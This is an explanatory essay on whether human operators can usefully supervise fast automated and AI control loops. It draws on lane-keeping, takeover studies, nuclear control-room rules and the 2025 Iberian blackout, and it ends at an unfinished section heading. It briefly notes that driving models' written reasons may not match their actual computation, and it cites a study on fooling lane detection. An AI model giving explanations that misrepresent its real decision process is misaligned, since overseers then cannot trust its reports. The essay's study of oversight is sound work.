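# Can a human operator usefully contribute judgement to an AI-driven control loop?

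## What does it mean to put a person inside a control loop?

Many machines now sense their surroundings, decide what to do and act without waiting for anyone. Cars hold their lanes, missile defences pick targets and software agents edit files. Engineers, regulators and armed forces often try to make such machines safer by adding a person to this cycle, either to approve each action or to watch and step in when something goes wrong. The operator is whoever has the job of supervising, advising, approving, stopping or taking over from the machine while it runs. Adding an operator is sometimes prudent, but one who acts late or misunderstands what is happening can leave the outcome no better or make it worse. How often that happens depends on how the cycle works.

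### A car that keeps its lane

A control loop is a repeating cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, decides, acts, and senses the result. Automated lane centring, a common feature of new cars, is one example. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022) describes its three steps. A program finds the lane lines in a camera image, a second program turns them into a steering angle, and a motor turns the wheel. The car moves, the camera takes a picture from the new position, and the cycle repeats. The loop is meant to keep the car close to the lane centre, and control engineers call its sideways distance from that centre the error.

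Feedback makes this a loop. In *Introduction to Control*, a lecture at Lund University, Bernhardsson (2020) explains feedback as comparing the actual result with the desired one and acting on the difference. Open-loop control instead means making a plan and executing it. An open-loop car would steer from a map of the bends with its camera off, and a gust of wind could carry it out of the lane. The gust is a disturbance, an outside influence that pushes the system off target. A feedback loop needs no forecast of the gust, because the next image shows the car out of place and the program steers it back.

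One common rule for the deciding step has three terms, as FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a control textbook, sets out. With $e$ for the error and $u$ for the steering command,

$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i\int_0^t e(s)\,ds + k_d\,\frac{de}{dt}.$$

The first term steers the car back in proportion to the present error. The integral term adds up past error, which removes the steady offset that a constant crosswind would otherwise leave. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, so the car starts to correct before it has drifted far.

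Cycle time is the length of one pass through the loop. In openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, the lane-finding program runs 20 times a second and steering commands go out 100 times a second, according to *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), a study of how to fool such systems. One steering adjustment moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 miles an hour, so a single bad decision has almost no effect and a problem takes many cycles to build. An operator too slow to check each cycle may still have time to notice a trend over many cycles. The time budget is what matters to the operator. It is the time between the first usable sign of a problem and the last moment at which an action can still help.

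Delay, the gap between an event and the response to it, does more than make the response late. A controller working from an old position keeps steering left after the car has already reached the centre, overshoots, and then repeats the mistake to the right. In the simplest model the car moves back towards the centre at a speed proportional to the error it had $\tau$ seconds ago:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k\,e(t-\tau).$$

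The swings die away only if $k\tau < \pi/2$, so the faster the loop corrects, the shorter the delay must be. The limit is about 1.6 seconds when $k = 1$ per second and about 0.4 seconds when $k = 4$ per second.

Real driving systems show the same sensitivity. *SWIFT* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes a driving decision every tenth of a second and tests it in simulation with delayed commands. The system completed 372 of 660 runs with no added delay, 344 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 110 with 500 milliseconds and 6 with a full second. A system designed for longer delays might degrade less, but a drop from 56% to 1% is hard to attribute to tuning.

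AI models can be slow too. In *DrivingBench* (2026), general-purpose AI models drove a real Toyota Corolla, which kept rolling while they worked out the next command. The median wait for a command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. Even with Astra, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between when a picture was taken and when the command based on it arrived.

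### What a learned decision rule changes

The three-term rule has three adjustable numbers, and an engineer can say what each one does. AI replaces such a rule with one learned from data. *FlashDrive* (2026) speeds up a driving model that has 10 billion adjustable numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. It cuts the model's decision time from 717 to 151 milliseconds, which is close to the pace of a steering loop.

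A learned rule also weighs far more information at once. The system that Wang and colleagues built takes in images from six or seven cameras, together with the car's motion and route. Older designs work in separate steps, so a person can inspect intermediate results such as the position of the lane line or the requested steering angle. Sato and Chen reported in 2022 that industry kept these steps for accountability and safety. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes a shift from separate modules to single models that take in images and language and output driving actions. Some of these models also write out their reasons, and the survey lists more interpretable decisions among their potential benefits, but the written reasons may not match the computation that steered the car.

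### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the machine cannot act until that person approves or supplies something. *Trusted Autonomy* (2017), a magazine article for engineers, describes such machines as working for a while, then stopping to wait for the human. A person is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. People are out of the loop when nobody is in a position to approve, supply anything or intervene.

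In the lane-keeping car, the right label for the driver depends on which loop is meant. To be strictly in the steering loop, a driver would have to approve 20 lane readings a second. A driver with a hand on the wheel is on the steering loop. The same driver is in the lane-changing loop if the car asks before it changes lanes, and is out of the fuel-injection loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, complains that people say "in the loop" without saying which loop they mean. Writers also define the terms differently. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses*, use "on the loop" only for users who control just the machine's planning, and "in the loop" for users who can start or stop the machine at will.

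An older idea, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology engineer Thomas Sheridan called supervisory control, deals with the problem better because it starts from the fact that there are several loops. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) compares the operator to a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. The computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and motors, and the operator sets the computer's starting conditions and occasionally adjusts it. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) represents this as a high-level loop through the person and a low-level loop through the machine, often with a delay between them.

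Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience. Small adjustments during monitoring happen with little or no delay. Going from an intervention back to new instructions takes longer, and going from experience back to a better plan takes longest. This last circuit is the outer loop, which sets the goals and limits for a faster inner loop. A driver who learns that lane centring works poorly where lane markings are worn, and stops using it on a certain road, has acted in the outer loop without steering the car.

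### Five kinds of input

"Human input" covers several quite different acts.

| Input | What the operator does | What the machine does meanwhile | Example in a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving | Accepts or rejects a proposed action | Waits | The car proposes a lane change and holds its lane until the driver agrees |
| Stopping | Halts the machine and supplies nothing in its place | Acts until the halt | A passenger presses a button and the car pulls over |
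| Taking over | Assumes direct control, an act known as a takeover | Acts until the transfer | The driver grips the wheel and steers round debris |
| Answering a question | Supplies a fact or a preference | Waits, or carries on cautiously | A distant worker tells the car that a lane lined with cones is open |
| Setting goals or limits | Fixes aims and bounds in advance | Acts freely within them | The owner forbids automated driving in snow |

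The distant worker provides remote assistance, answering queries from an autonomous vehicle without steering or braking it. In an override, an operator replaces the machine's decision with another, either for one action or for an entire takeover. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts software agents into similar categories by the role left to the user. A collaborator can take control of the work at any time, a consultant gives preferences and directions, an approver signs off consequential steps, and an observer has only an emergency off-switch. (The fifth role, confusingly called "operator", belongs to a user who directs all the work.) In one example, an agent with an approver picks a format for a report and asks for a yes, which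 the user can give with a click. An agent with a consultant instead asks what the report should achieve, which draws on what the user knows. Feng and colleagues treat the choice of role as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is.

### When input counts as useful

Input is useful when it raises joint performance, meaning how well the person and the machine do together, above what the machine achieves alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, give this comparison an exact form under the name "AI augmentation". For each case they record whether the person's own judgement was right, whether the machine's was, and whether the final decision was. The joint system beats the machine if

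$$P(\text{final right}) > P(\text{machine right}).$$

Suppose that whenever person and machine agree, the final decision follows them both. The cases common to the two sides then cancel, and what remains is

$$P(\text{person right, machine wrong, final right}) > P(\text{person wrong, machine right, final wrong}).$$

Campagner and colleagues call it corrective overriding when the operator reverses a wrong machine decision, and detrimental overriding when the operator reverses a right one. To improve the results, the operator has to correct more decisions than they spoil, which is hard when the machine is good. If a machine gets 990 of 1,000 decisions right, an operator who catches half of its 10 errors gains 5 correct decisions. But if the same operator wrongly reverses just one in a hundred of the good decisions, that loses about 10, and the machine would have done better alone.

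Errors are seldom equally serious, but counting cases treats them as if they were. If missing one pedestrian is worse than making a hundred needless stops, we have to weight each override by its consequences, and an operator who is often wrong may still be well worth having.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better by itself. Few of those tasks resemble a fast control loop, but the results show that a study can report a benefit from teamwork even when one partner would have done better alone. Some combinations do beat both partners. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*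 (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's help scored about 10% above the better of the human-only and AI-only arrangements, though reordering stock leaves more time to think than a fast control loop does.

A control loop may also include a person for reasons other than performance. The law may require one, someone may have to answer for the result, or a patient may have a moral claim to a human decision. These reasons can justify an operator who doesn't improve performance, or even one who slightly worsens it, but they aren't evidence that the operator makes the system work better.

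### Four conditions

An operator's input raises joint performance only if it arrives in time, the operator knows the system's state and trend and has information or judgement that the machine lacks, and the system uses the input correctly.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a different set of conditions: causal power over the system, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies their list to interface design. Causal power and knowledge overlap with the conditions above. Self-control and intentions are useful additions, since a bored or unwilling operator may fail even when every display works. But Sterz and colleagues ask when oversight reduces risk, so their list contains no explicit test of whether the operator judges better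 than the machine alone.

A correct judgement can come too late to help. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide, starts to drift sideways at half a metre a second. It reaches the line in 1.8 seconds. If a remote supervisor needs two seconds to notice the drift and press a button, the car has already begun to cross the line by the time they send the right command. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* points out that network delays add to the risk when the supervisor is far away.

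Human factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing a system's state and trend and understanding what they mean. Good automation can destroy this awareness by compensating for a fault and so hiding it from the operator. Cowen and Williams describe an unmanned boat that adds engine thrust to make up for a propeller fouled with seaweed. The boat holds its speed, so an operator who watches only the speed sees nothing wrong while the engine's reserve runs down. When the reserve is gone, the boat fails suddenly. Cowen and Williams want the display to show how hard the automation is compensating and whether that effort is rising or falling.

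An operator can be prompt and well informed and still have nothing to add. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) repeats the advice that designers should identify a concrete source of gain, such as different information or different objectives, before they assume that a person will help. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In the same set-up with pictures of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust themselves. In 1984 Sheridan and Hennessy reported a general belief that human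 supervisors did far better than computers in unusual circumstances, partly because engineers could not write down the equations and criteria for those circumstances. Engineers do not need to write these down for a learned rule, so that argument is somewhat weaker now.

Finally, a sound and timely command achieves nothing if the machine mishandles it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a stop button that does not work, and call such controls "pseudo-options". Feedback itself can cause subtler failures. A lane-centring program that cannot tell a driver's pull on the wheel from a gust of wind will treat both as disturbances and steer against the driver.

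## How much time does a fast loop leave for a person?

Timing is the easiest of the four conditions to check, because researchers have measured how fast people respond and investigators have timed how fast machines go wrong. An operator's response has four parts: detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing what it is, choosing what to do, and doing it. If $B$ is the time budget, the operator can help only when

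$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{choose}} + t_{\text{act}} \le B.$$

The parts can overlap a little. A driver's hands may start moving while the eyes are still searching the road.

### From a quarter of a second to many minutes

A person waiting for a light to come on can press a key in about a quarter of a second if their finger is already on it and they have nothing to diagnose or choose. Responses while driving take longer. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, cite an experiment in which drivers braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, a 60-second countdown warned drivers that automated driving was about to end, and they took control after 19.8 seconds on average. Those drivers weren't necessarily slow, since they had a full minute to take over.

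Acting on an alert can take longer than understanding it. In experiments by Zhang and others, drivers needed more time to move their arms from another task to the wheel than to perceive and process the alert. Of the stages in a response, diagnosis probably varies most in how long it takes. A driver who has been watching the road may need almost no time for it, while a control-room crew faced with many alarms at once may need many minutes. An operator who has lost situation awareness has to rebuild it first.

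### Why delay limits correction

For a single action, such as pressing a stop button, the time budget is the only limit that matters. An operator who keeps correcting an error as it changes, as a driver does when steering, faces another one. The delay equation for lane keeping applies to the operator too, with $K$ for the rate of correction and $T$ for the operator's delay:

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -K\,e(t-T).$$

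To see how the error behaves, we can try the solution $e(t) = \exp(st)$, which works if

$$s = -K\exp(-sT).$$

When $s$ is a negative real number, the error dies away smoothly. Writing $s = -y/T$ turns the condition into $y\exp(-y) = KT$. The left side peaks at $1/\mathrm{e}$ (about 0.37) when $y = 1$, so the error can die away smoothly only if $KT \le 1/\mathrm{e}$. Above that value, the error overshoots and swings from side to side.

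The swings neither grow nor fade when $s$ is purely imaginary, $s = i\omega$. Matching the sizes of the two sides then gives $\omega = K$, and matching their angles gives $\omega T = \pi/2$. Together these give $KT = \pi/2$, the edge of the stable range $KT < \pi/2$ given earlier. At that limit each correction comes a quarter of a cycle late, so the operator pushes hardest just as the error passes through zero.

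The table compares an attentive driver, whose delay is 0.3 seconds, with a distant supervisor who needs 10 seconds to notice, understand and respond. Its last two rows apply when each corrects at the fastest rate that causes no swings.

| | Delay of 0.3 seconds | Delay of 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correction is stable below | $K = 5.2$ per second | $K = 0.16$ per second |
| Correction causes no swings up to | $K = 1.2$ per second | $K = 0.037$ per second |
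| Time to remove 90% of a sudden error | 1.4 seconds | 46 seconds |
| The operator can clearly reduce a regular disturbance if one cycle lasts more than | 4.3 seconds | 2.4 minutes |

The car in the earlier example drifts sideways at half a metre a second, with 0.9 metres to spare on each side. The driver keeps it in the lane, about 0.4 metres off centre. By the time the supervisor's first correction arrives, the car is 5 metres off centre. Correcting harder makes the error worse, because the car's swings under the supervisor already grow without limit at $K = 0.2$ per second.

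The supervisor can still manage errors that build over many minutes, such as a slowly filling tank or a delivery fleet that is falling behind schedule. Responding to faster errors can make them worse. In this model, a supervisor who responds to a disturbance that repeats once a minute makes it about 40% larger. The equation leaves out a person's ability to recognise the pattern and act before the next disturbance, but that works only while the timing stays regular.

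The equation looks too simple to describe a human being, yet it fits quite well in one important case. In the 1960s the American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues measured pilots as they tracked unpredictable signals with various simulated controls. The pilots adapted to each machine, so that pilot and machine together behaved in much the same way every time. This is the crossover model:

$$Y_p(i\omega)\,Y_c(i\omega) \approx \frac{\omega_c\exp(-i\omega\tau)}{i\omega}.$$

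Here $Y_p$ describes the pilot's response to a signal of frequency $\omega$, and $Y_c$ describes the machine's. The approximation holds around the crossover frequency $\omega_c$, above which pilot and machine together respond too weakly to follow the signal. It has the same form as the delay equation, with $K = \omega_c$ and $T = \tau$. A pilot compensates for a sluggish aircraft by anticipating its motion. This lengthens the effective delay, but the delay stays within some tenths of a second. An operator who has been watching a screen where little happens for an hour will do worse than McRuer's subjects, who were practised and gave their whole attention to one error.

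### How long drivers need to take over

Most measurements of people returning to a control loop come from cars. Takeover time usually runs from an alert, or from the event itself, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Zhang and colleagues gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

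Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so 2.72 seconds is not a human constant. A 2017 review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that drivers with a time budget of 3 seconds took over after 1.14 seconds on average, while those with 7 seconds took 3.04. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat.

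Takeover time also depends on the circumstances. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model gives 2.15 seconds for an urgent takeover in a highly automated car when the driver hears an alert while doing a visual task with nothing in the hands. The figure rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding a device, or to 2.58 if the driver instead has to allow for other traffic. Drivers were also about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. In most of the 129 studies the same people went through several conditions, whereas a driver in a real emergency is mostly facing one for the first time, so the averages probably understate how long a real takeover would take.

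Crashes come from the drivers who are slowest to respond, but studies often left out people who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators. Zhang and colleagues state that no one can determine a safe time budget from their results.

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed time budget for taking over suits all drivers and situations. They calculated a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, well under the simulator average. But takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a budget based on the mean would be too short for many drivers. More warning isn't always better, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict each driver's takeover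 time and add a buffer. That seems sensible, but the car would have to make the prediction before the driver has done anything, and the slowest responses are probably the hardest to predict.

Drivers also need time to regain steady control after they first touch the wheel. In *Transition to manual*, a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after automation switched off, whether it did so at regular intervals or based on how long the driver had looked away. A driver can therefore count as having taken over in under three seconds and still be steering poorly half a minute later.

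Recordings from real roads show something similar for braking. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers in cars whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the cars would take to meet if neither changed speed) was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

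This doesn't mean that the takeovers did harm, because the danger was already growing, braking needs time to work, and nobody knows what the assistance would have done if the driver had left it on. Many drivers had reacted promptly, and in 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, they began to act before the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou also fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after takeover, then ran it on the seconds before. Disengagement was more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the modelled driver would have allowed at that distance. Drivers seem to have noticed a real problem, and the gap kept shrinking for another second or so while their response took effect.

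UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, lets drivers of approved cars stop watching the road. When the system approaches a limit, it signals the driver to take over (a "transition demand") and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car waits at least 10 seconds from the start of the demand before beginning a minimum-risk manoeuvre, usually slowing to a stop. A severe failure may trigger this manoeuvre at once, and if a collision is imminent, the car itself must brake or take evasive action.

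Ten seconds is nearly four times the mean that Zhang and colleagues found, but only about a quarter of the time that Merat's drivers took to steady their steering. At 130 kilometres an hour, the top speed that the amended regulation allows, a car covers 361 metres in that time. The arrangement is defensible because the car can stop even if the driver is asleep. A driver who responds in time makes it unnecessary for the car to stop on the motorway.

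### Half an hour in a nuclear control room

Nuclear regulators ask how long a plant can stay safe without operator action, and require designers to make that long enough for people to think. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), the guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes how to compare the time available after a fault with the time operators need to respond. Engineers model the fault to find the time available. Specialists in human performance work out the time required by analysing the operators' tasks, watching the operators work or running simulations.

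The clock starts when an indication tells the operators that the plant needs a safety system, at a moment the guide labels $T_1$. The operators detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, and are ready to act at $T_p$. Designers may not count on them to begin until

$$T_2 = \max(T_1 + 30\text{ minutes},\; T_p).$$

The operators must finish, at $T_c$, before $T_3$, the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition. Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes to work out what is wrong and 5 minutes to open valves. They would probably be done after 17 minutes, but the designer has to assume 35. If the cooling water would run out after 25 minutes, the valves must open automatically or the tank must be bigger.

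The 30-minute figure is a design rule based on the view that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed, surrounded by alarms and not yet sure what is happening. The rule is meant to ensure that nothing essential depends on them during that time. The ONR states that the figure doesn't come from timing operators. European regulators and the International Atomic Energy Agency use the same half-hour for reactor control rooms, and the agency's guidance gives 60 minutes as an example for work elsewhere in the plant.

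The ONR allows operators to act sooner. They can start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to revive one that has failed, but the design should not let them switch off one that is responding correctly. The ONR also accepts exceptions where diagnosis is trivial. For example, a crane driver who is already handling a load, hears a clear alarm and only ever has to stop may count as responding in much less than half an hour.

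How much safer automation is in the early period remains uncertain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began looking for its own time criterion in 1978. The NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early phase and once in 1,000 later on, against about once in 10,000 for automatic controls. These figures were not measured, and the NRC acknowledged very large uncertainties. It closed the matter in 2000 with no new requirement, because it judged that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. A fixed half-hour is therefore one cautious answer among several. A car or a missile defence can't stay safe without intervention for nearly that long, so the same reasoning leads to automatic protection.

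### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. Control-room staff, protective relays and conventional controllers ran this loop, without AI. The case is relevant because the same people, with the same equipment, kept up with events for half an hour but could not keep up in the last minute and a half.

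The problem was voltage. In an alternating-current grid, some power, called reactive power, only moves back and forth between pieces of equipment. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Power stations can do this, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect to the grid for this purpose. Long transmission lines that carry little power supply reactive power and raise the voltage.

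At 12:03 power and voltage on the grid began to swing about once every 1.6 seconds. At 12:19 another oscillation started, with a cycle of 5 seconds, as large regions of the European grid swung against one another. Nobody in a control room can counter swings like these one by one. Staff at Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, instead did the work of an outer loop by changing the grid so that the swings would die out. They cut exports to France and Portugal, put a direct-current link to France on constant power, and switched in more transmission lines, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) gives the number of lines as 11.

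The oscillations had subsided by 12:22, and the investigators credited the measures. Red Eléctrica suspects that a fault inside one solar plant drove the faster oscillation. If so, that oscillation may have ended partly because the plant stabilised.

The measures also raised the voltage, because with lower exports and more lines in service, each line carried less power. The oscillations had earlier pulled the voltage down, to 375 kilovolts in places on a network that normally runs near 400, so the operators had disconnected some shunt reactors to raise it. That was reasonable while the voltage was low, but a few minutes later the reactors were still off and added to the rise, the kind of overshoot that delay causes in steering.

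The operators saw the rise and began to reconnect reactors at 12:22. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators on its official investigation, credits the reconnections with steadying the voltage until 12:32. Red Eléctrica also asked for another gas-fired plant to help control the voltage, but the one it chose needed an hour and a half to start.

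The loop then sped up. The times below come from ENTSO-E and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's final report.

| Time | Seconds since 12:32:00 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltage starts to rise at many points as large wind and solar plants reduce output |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 megawatts |
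| 12:33:17 | 77 | A further 928 megawatts begins to disconnect across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The last link to France fails and the system collapses |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further, and the higher voltage disconnected the next plant. Many wind and solar plants added to the voltage rise even before they tripped, because their settings tied the reactive power they absorbed to the power they generated. When their output fell, they absorbed less, regardless of the voltage.

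At 12:32 the operators had about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected. Connecting the rest could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to decide on each connection and make it by hand, and according to ENTSO-E they could not do so in time.

How much time the operators had depends on what counts as the first usable sign. They had about ten minutes from 12:22, when the voltage began to rise, and they used them. But pv magazine reports that they had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, so they couldn't easily see how little reserve was left. They had 57 seconds from 12:32:00 until the first large loss, and 79 until the grid fell out of step. Even the Granada trip was a poor warning, because according to Red Eléctrica the voltage on the transmission side was still within limits.

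The Expert Panel recommended that grid operators switch shunt reactors automatically, according to Power Magazine. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports a softer recommendation, that operators analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach. In both accounts, the panel regarded manual switching as a weakness. Its simulations indicated that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but they don't establish that automatic reactors alone would have been enough. Red Eléctrica, which has an interest in the answer, puts much of the blame on power stations that failed to absorb the reactive power they were supposed to.

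Automatic equipment also failed that day. The relays that disconnected generators acted within fractions of a second, and some tripped at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Emergency systems in both countries automatically cut off customers, as designed. Their speed didn't help because they were designed for a different fault, a shortage of generation, which shows up as falling frequency. Cutting off customers also tends to raise the voltage.

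Replacing the relays with an AI controller would not have given the operators more time, because the physics of the grid determined how fast the blackout developed. In any loop that AI runs, the system being controlled likewise limits the time a person has, though the blackout offers no evidence on whether a person can follow or check a learned controller's decisions. The division of work between people and preset rules also applies to such loops. People could usefully change exports, lines and reactors over several minutes, provided they could see how much voltage margin each change used up. In the final 84 seconds, only rules set beforehand could take effect in time. For example, Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, but some generators were only required to stay connected up to that same voltage. Engineers and regulators had years to add a margin between the two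 limits.

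## Can an operator know what state the system is in and where it is heading?

Having time to act helps operators only if they know what the system is doing. The Spanish grid operators had ten minutes while the voltage rose, but they had no live display of the reserve they were using up. Operators also need to predict where the system is heading, because they can read every instrument correctly and still be badly wrong about the next fifteen minutes.

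### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Mica Endsley, the American engineer whose definition of situation awareness became the standard one, divides it into three levels, each of which depends on those below it. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* explains that perception is picking up the relevant facts, comprehension is combining them into a picture of what is going on, and projection is predicting how the situation will develop.

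Take a tank of cooling water that normally holds 200 litres and has sprung a leak. An operator who reads 180 litres on the gauge has perceived the level. If the operator also notices that the inlet valve is fully open and concludes that water is escaping, that is comprehension. Projection means working out how long the water will last. The level is falling by 6 litres a minute, so simple division gives 30 minutes. But if the leak itself grows by 1 litre a minute every minute, the tank runs dry after $s$ minutes, where

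$$6s + \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 = 180,$$

which gives about 14 minutes. The operator read the gauge correctly and understood the fault, yet overestimated the remaining time by a factor of two.

Projection is the hardest level because any mistake at the other two carries into it, and the operator must also predict how the rates will change, how the controller will respond, and what effect their own next action will have. An operator who misreads a gauge can look again, but no instrument can check a forecast before the time it covers.

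Incident records, by contrast, seem to show that people fail more often at perceiving the current state than at projecting where it is heading. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents that pilots and controllers reported between 1986 and 1992. About three-quarters of the awareness errors were failures of perception, and only about 3% were failures of projection. The most common single error was failing to monitor available information, usually because another task had distracted the pilot. These counts probably understate the difficulty of projection, since a pilot who never noticed the altitude could not go on to mispredict it. Gawron also lists 14 accidents in which awareness played a part. Two of them involved a projection error, including one in which the aircraft ran out of fuel.

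*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care*, an analysis of 200 reported incidents, uses a version of Endsley's scheme that lists two ways to mispredict the future. One is "over-projection of current trends", which describes the 30-minute answer. The other is having no adequate mental model of the system.

### How a controller hides a fault

The operator at the tank knew that something was wrong, but automatic control can hide even that, as it did when the unmanned boat's engine compensated for a fouled propeller. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that a controller can "camouflage" a failure in this way. She was writing about chemical plants and cockpits, but any feedback controller can hide a fault by compensating for it.

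The same tank shows how it happens. Pumps draw 40 litres a minute from it, and a controller opens the inlet valve just far enough to keep the tank at 200 litres. The valve can supply 100 litres a minute at most. At minute 0 a leak begins, and it grows by $r = 1$ litre a minute every minute. The controller uses the first two terms of the three-term rule, with $e$ now standing for the missing litres. To keep up with the leak, the inflow has to rise steadily. Once $e$ has settled, the proportional term is constant, so the whole rise must come from the integral term, which grows at a rate of $k_i e$. Therefore

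$$k_i e = r, \qquad e = \frac{r}{k_i}.$$

With $k_i = 0.5$, the water settles 2 litres below its target. That is 1% of the tank, which few people would notice on a gauge.

| Minute | Leak (litres a minute) | Inlet valve | Water in the tank (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% open | 200 |
| 30 | 30 | 70% open | 198 |
| 60 | 60 | Fully open | 198 |
| 66 | 66 | Fully open | 180, and the low-level alarm sounds |
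| 70 | 70 | Fully open | 148 |
| 80 | 80 | Fully open | Empty |

For an hour the level hardly moves, though the valve has been opening further since the leak began. Then the valve can open no further, and the tank loses $s^2/2$ litres in the next $s$ minutes. An operator who relies on the level alarm has only 14 of the 80 minutes left to act. A better controller makes the leak harder to notice from the level, because it holds the level flatter for just as long.

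*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot was unaware of the problem until the compensation failed. The jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

The fault can also lie in the machine's sensor data. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston, and the cable to its satellite navigation antenna soon came loose. The receiver began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current pushing it sideways, and the autopilot steered by those estimates. About 34 hours later the ship ran aground near Nantucket, some 17 miles off course, while its display still showed it on track. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, see a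 pattern common to this grounding and several air crashes, in which a small trigger leads to a misunderstanding between crew and automation that deepens over time. The officers had other ways to fix their position, but people have little reason to use them when the display shows the ship where they expect it to be.

### What watching does to the operator

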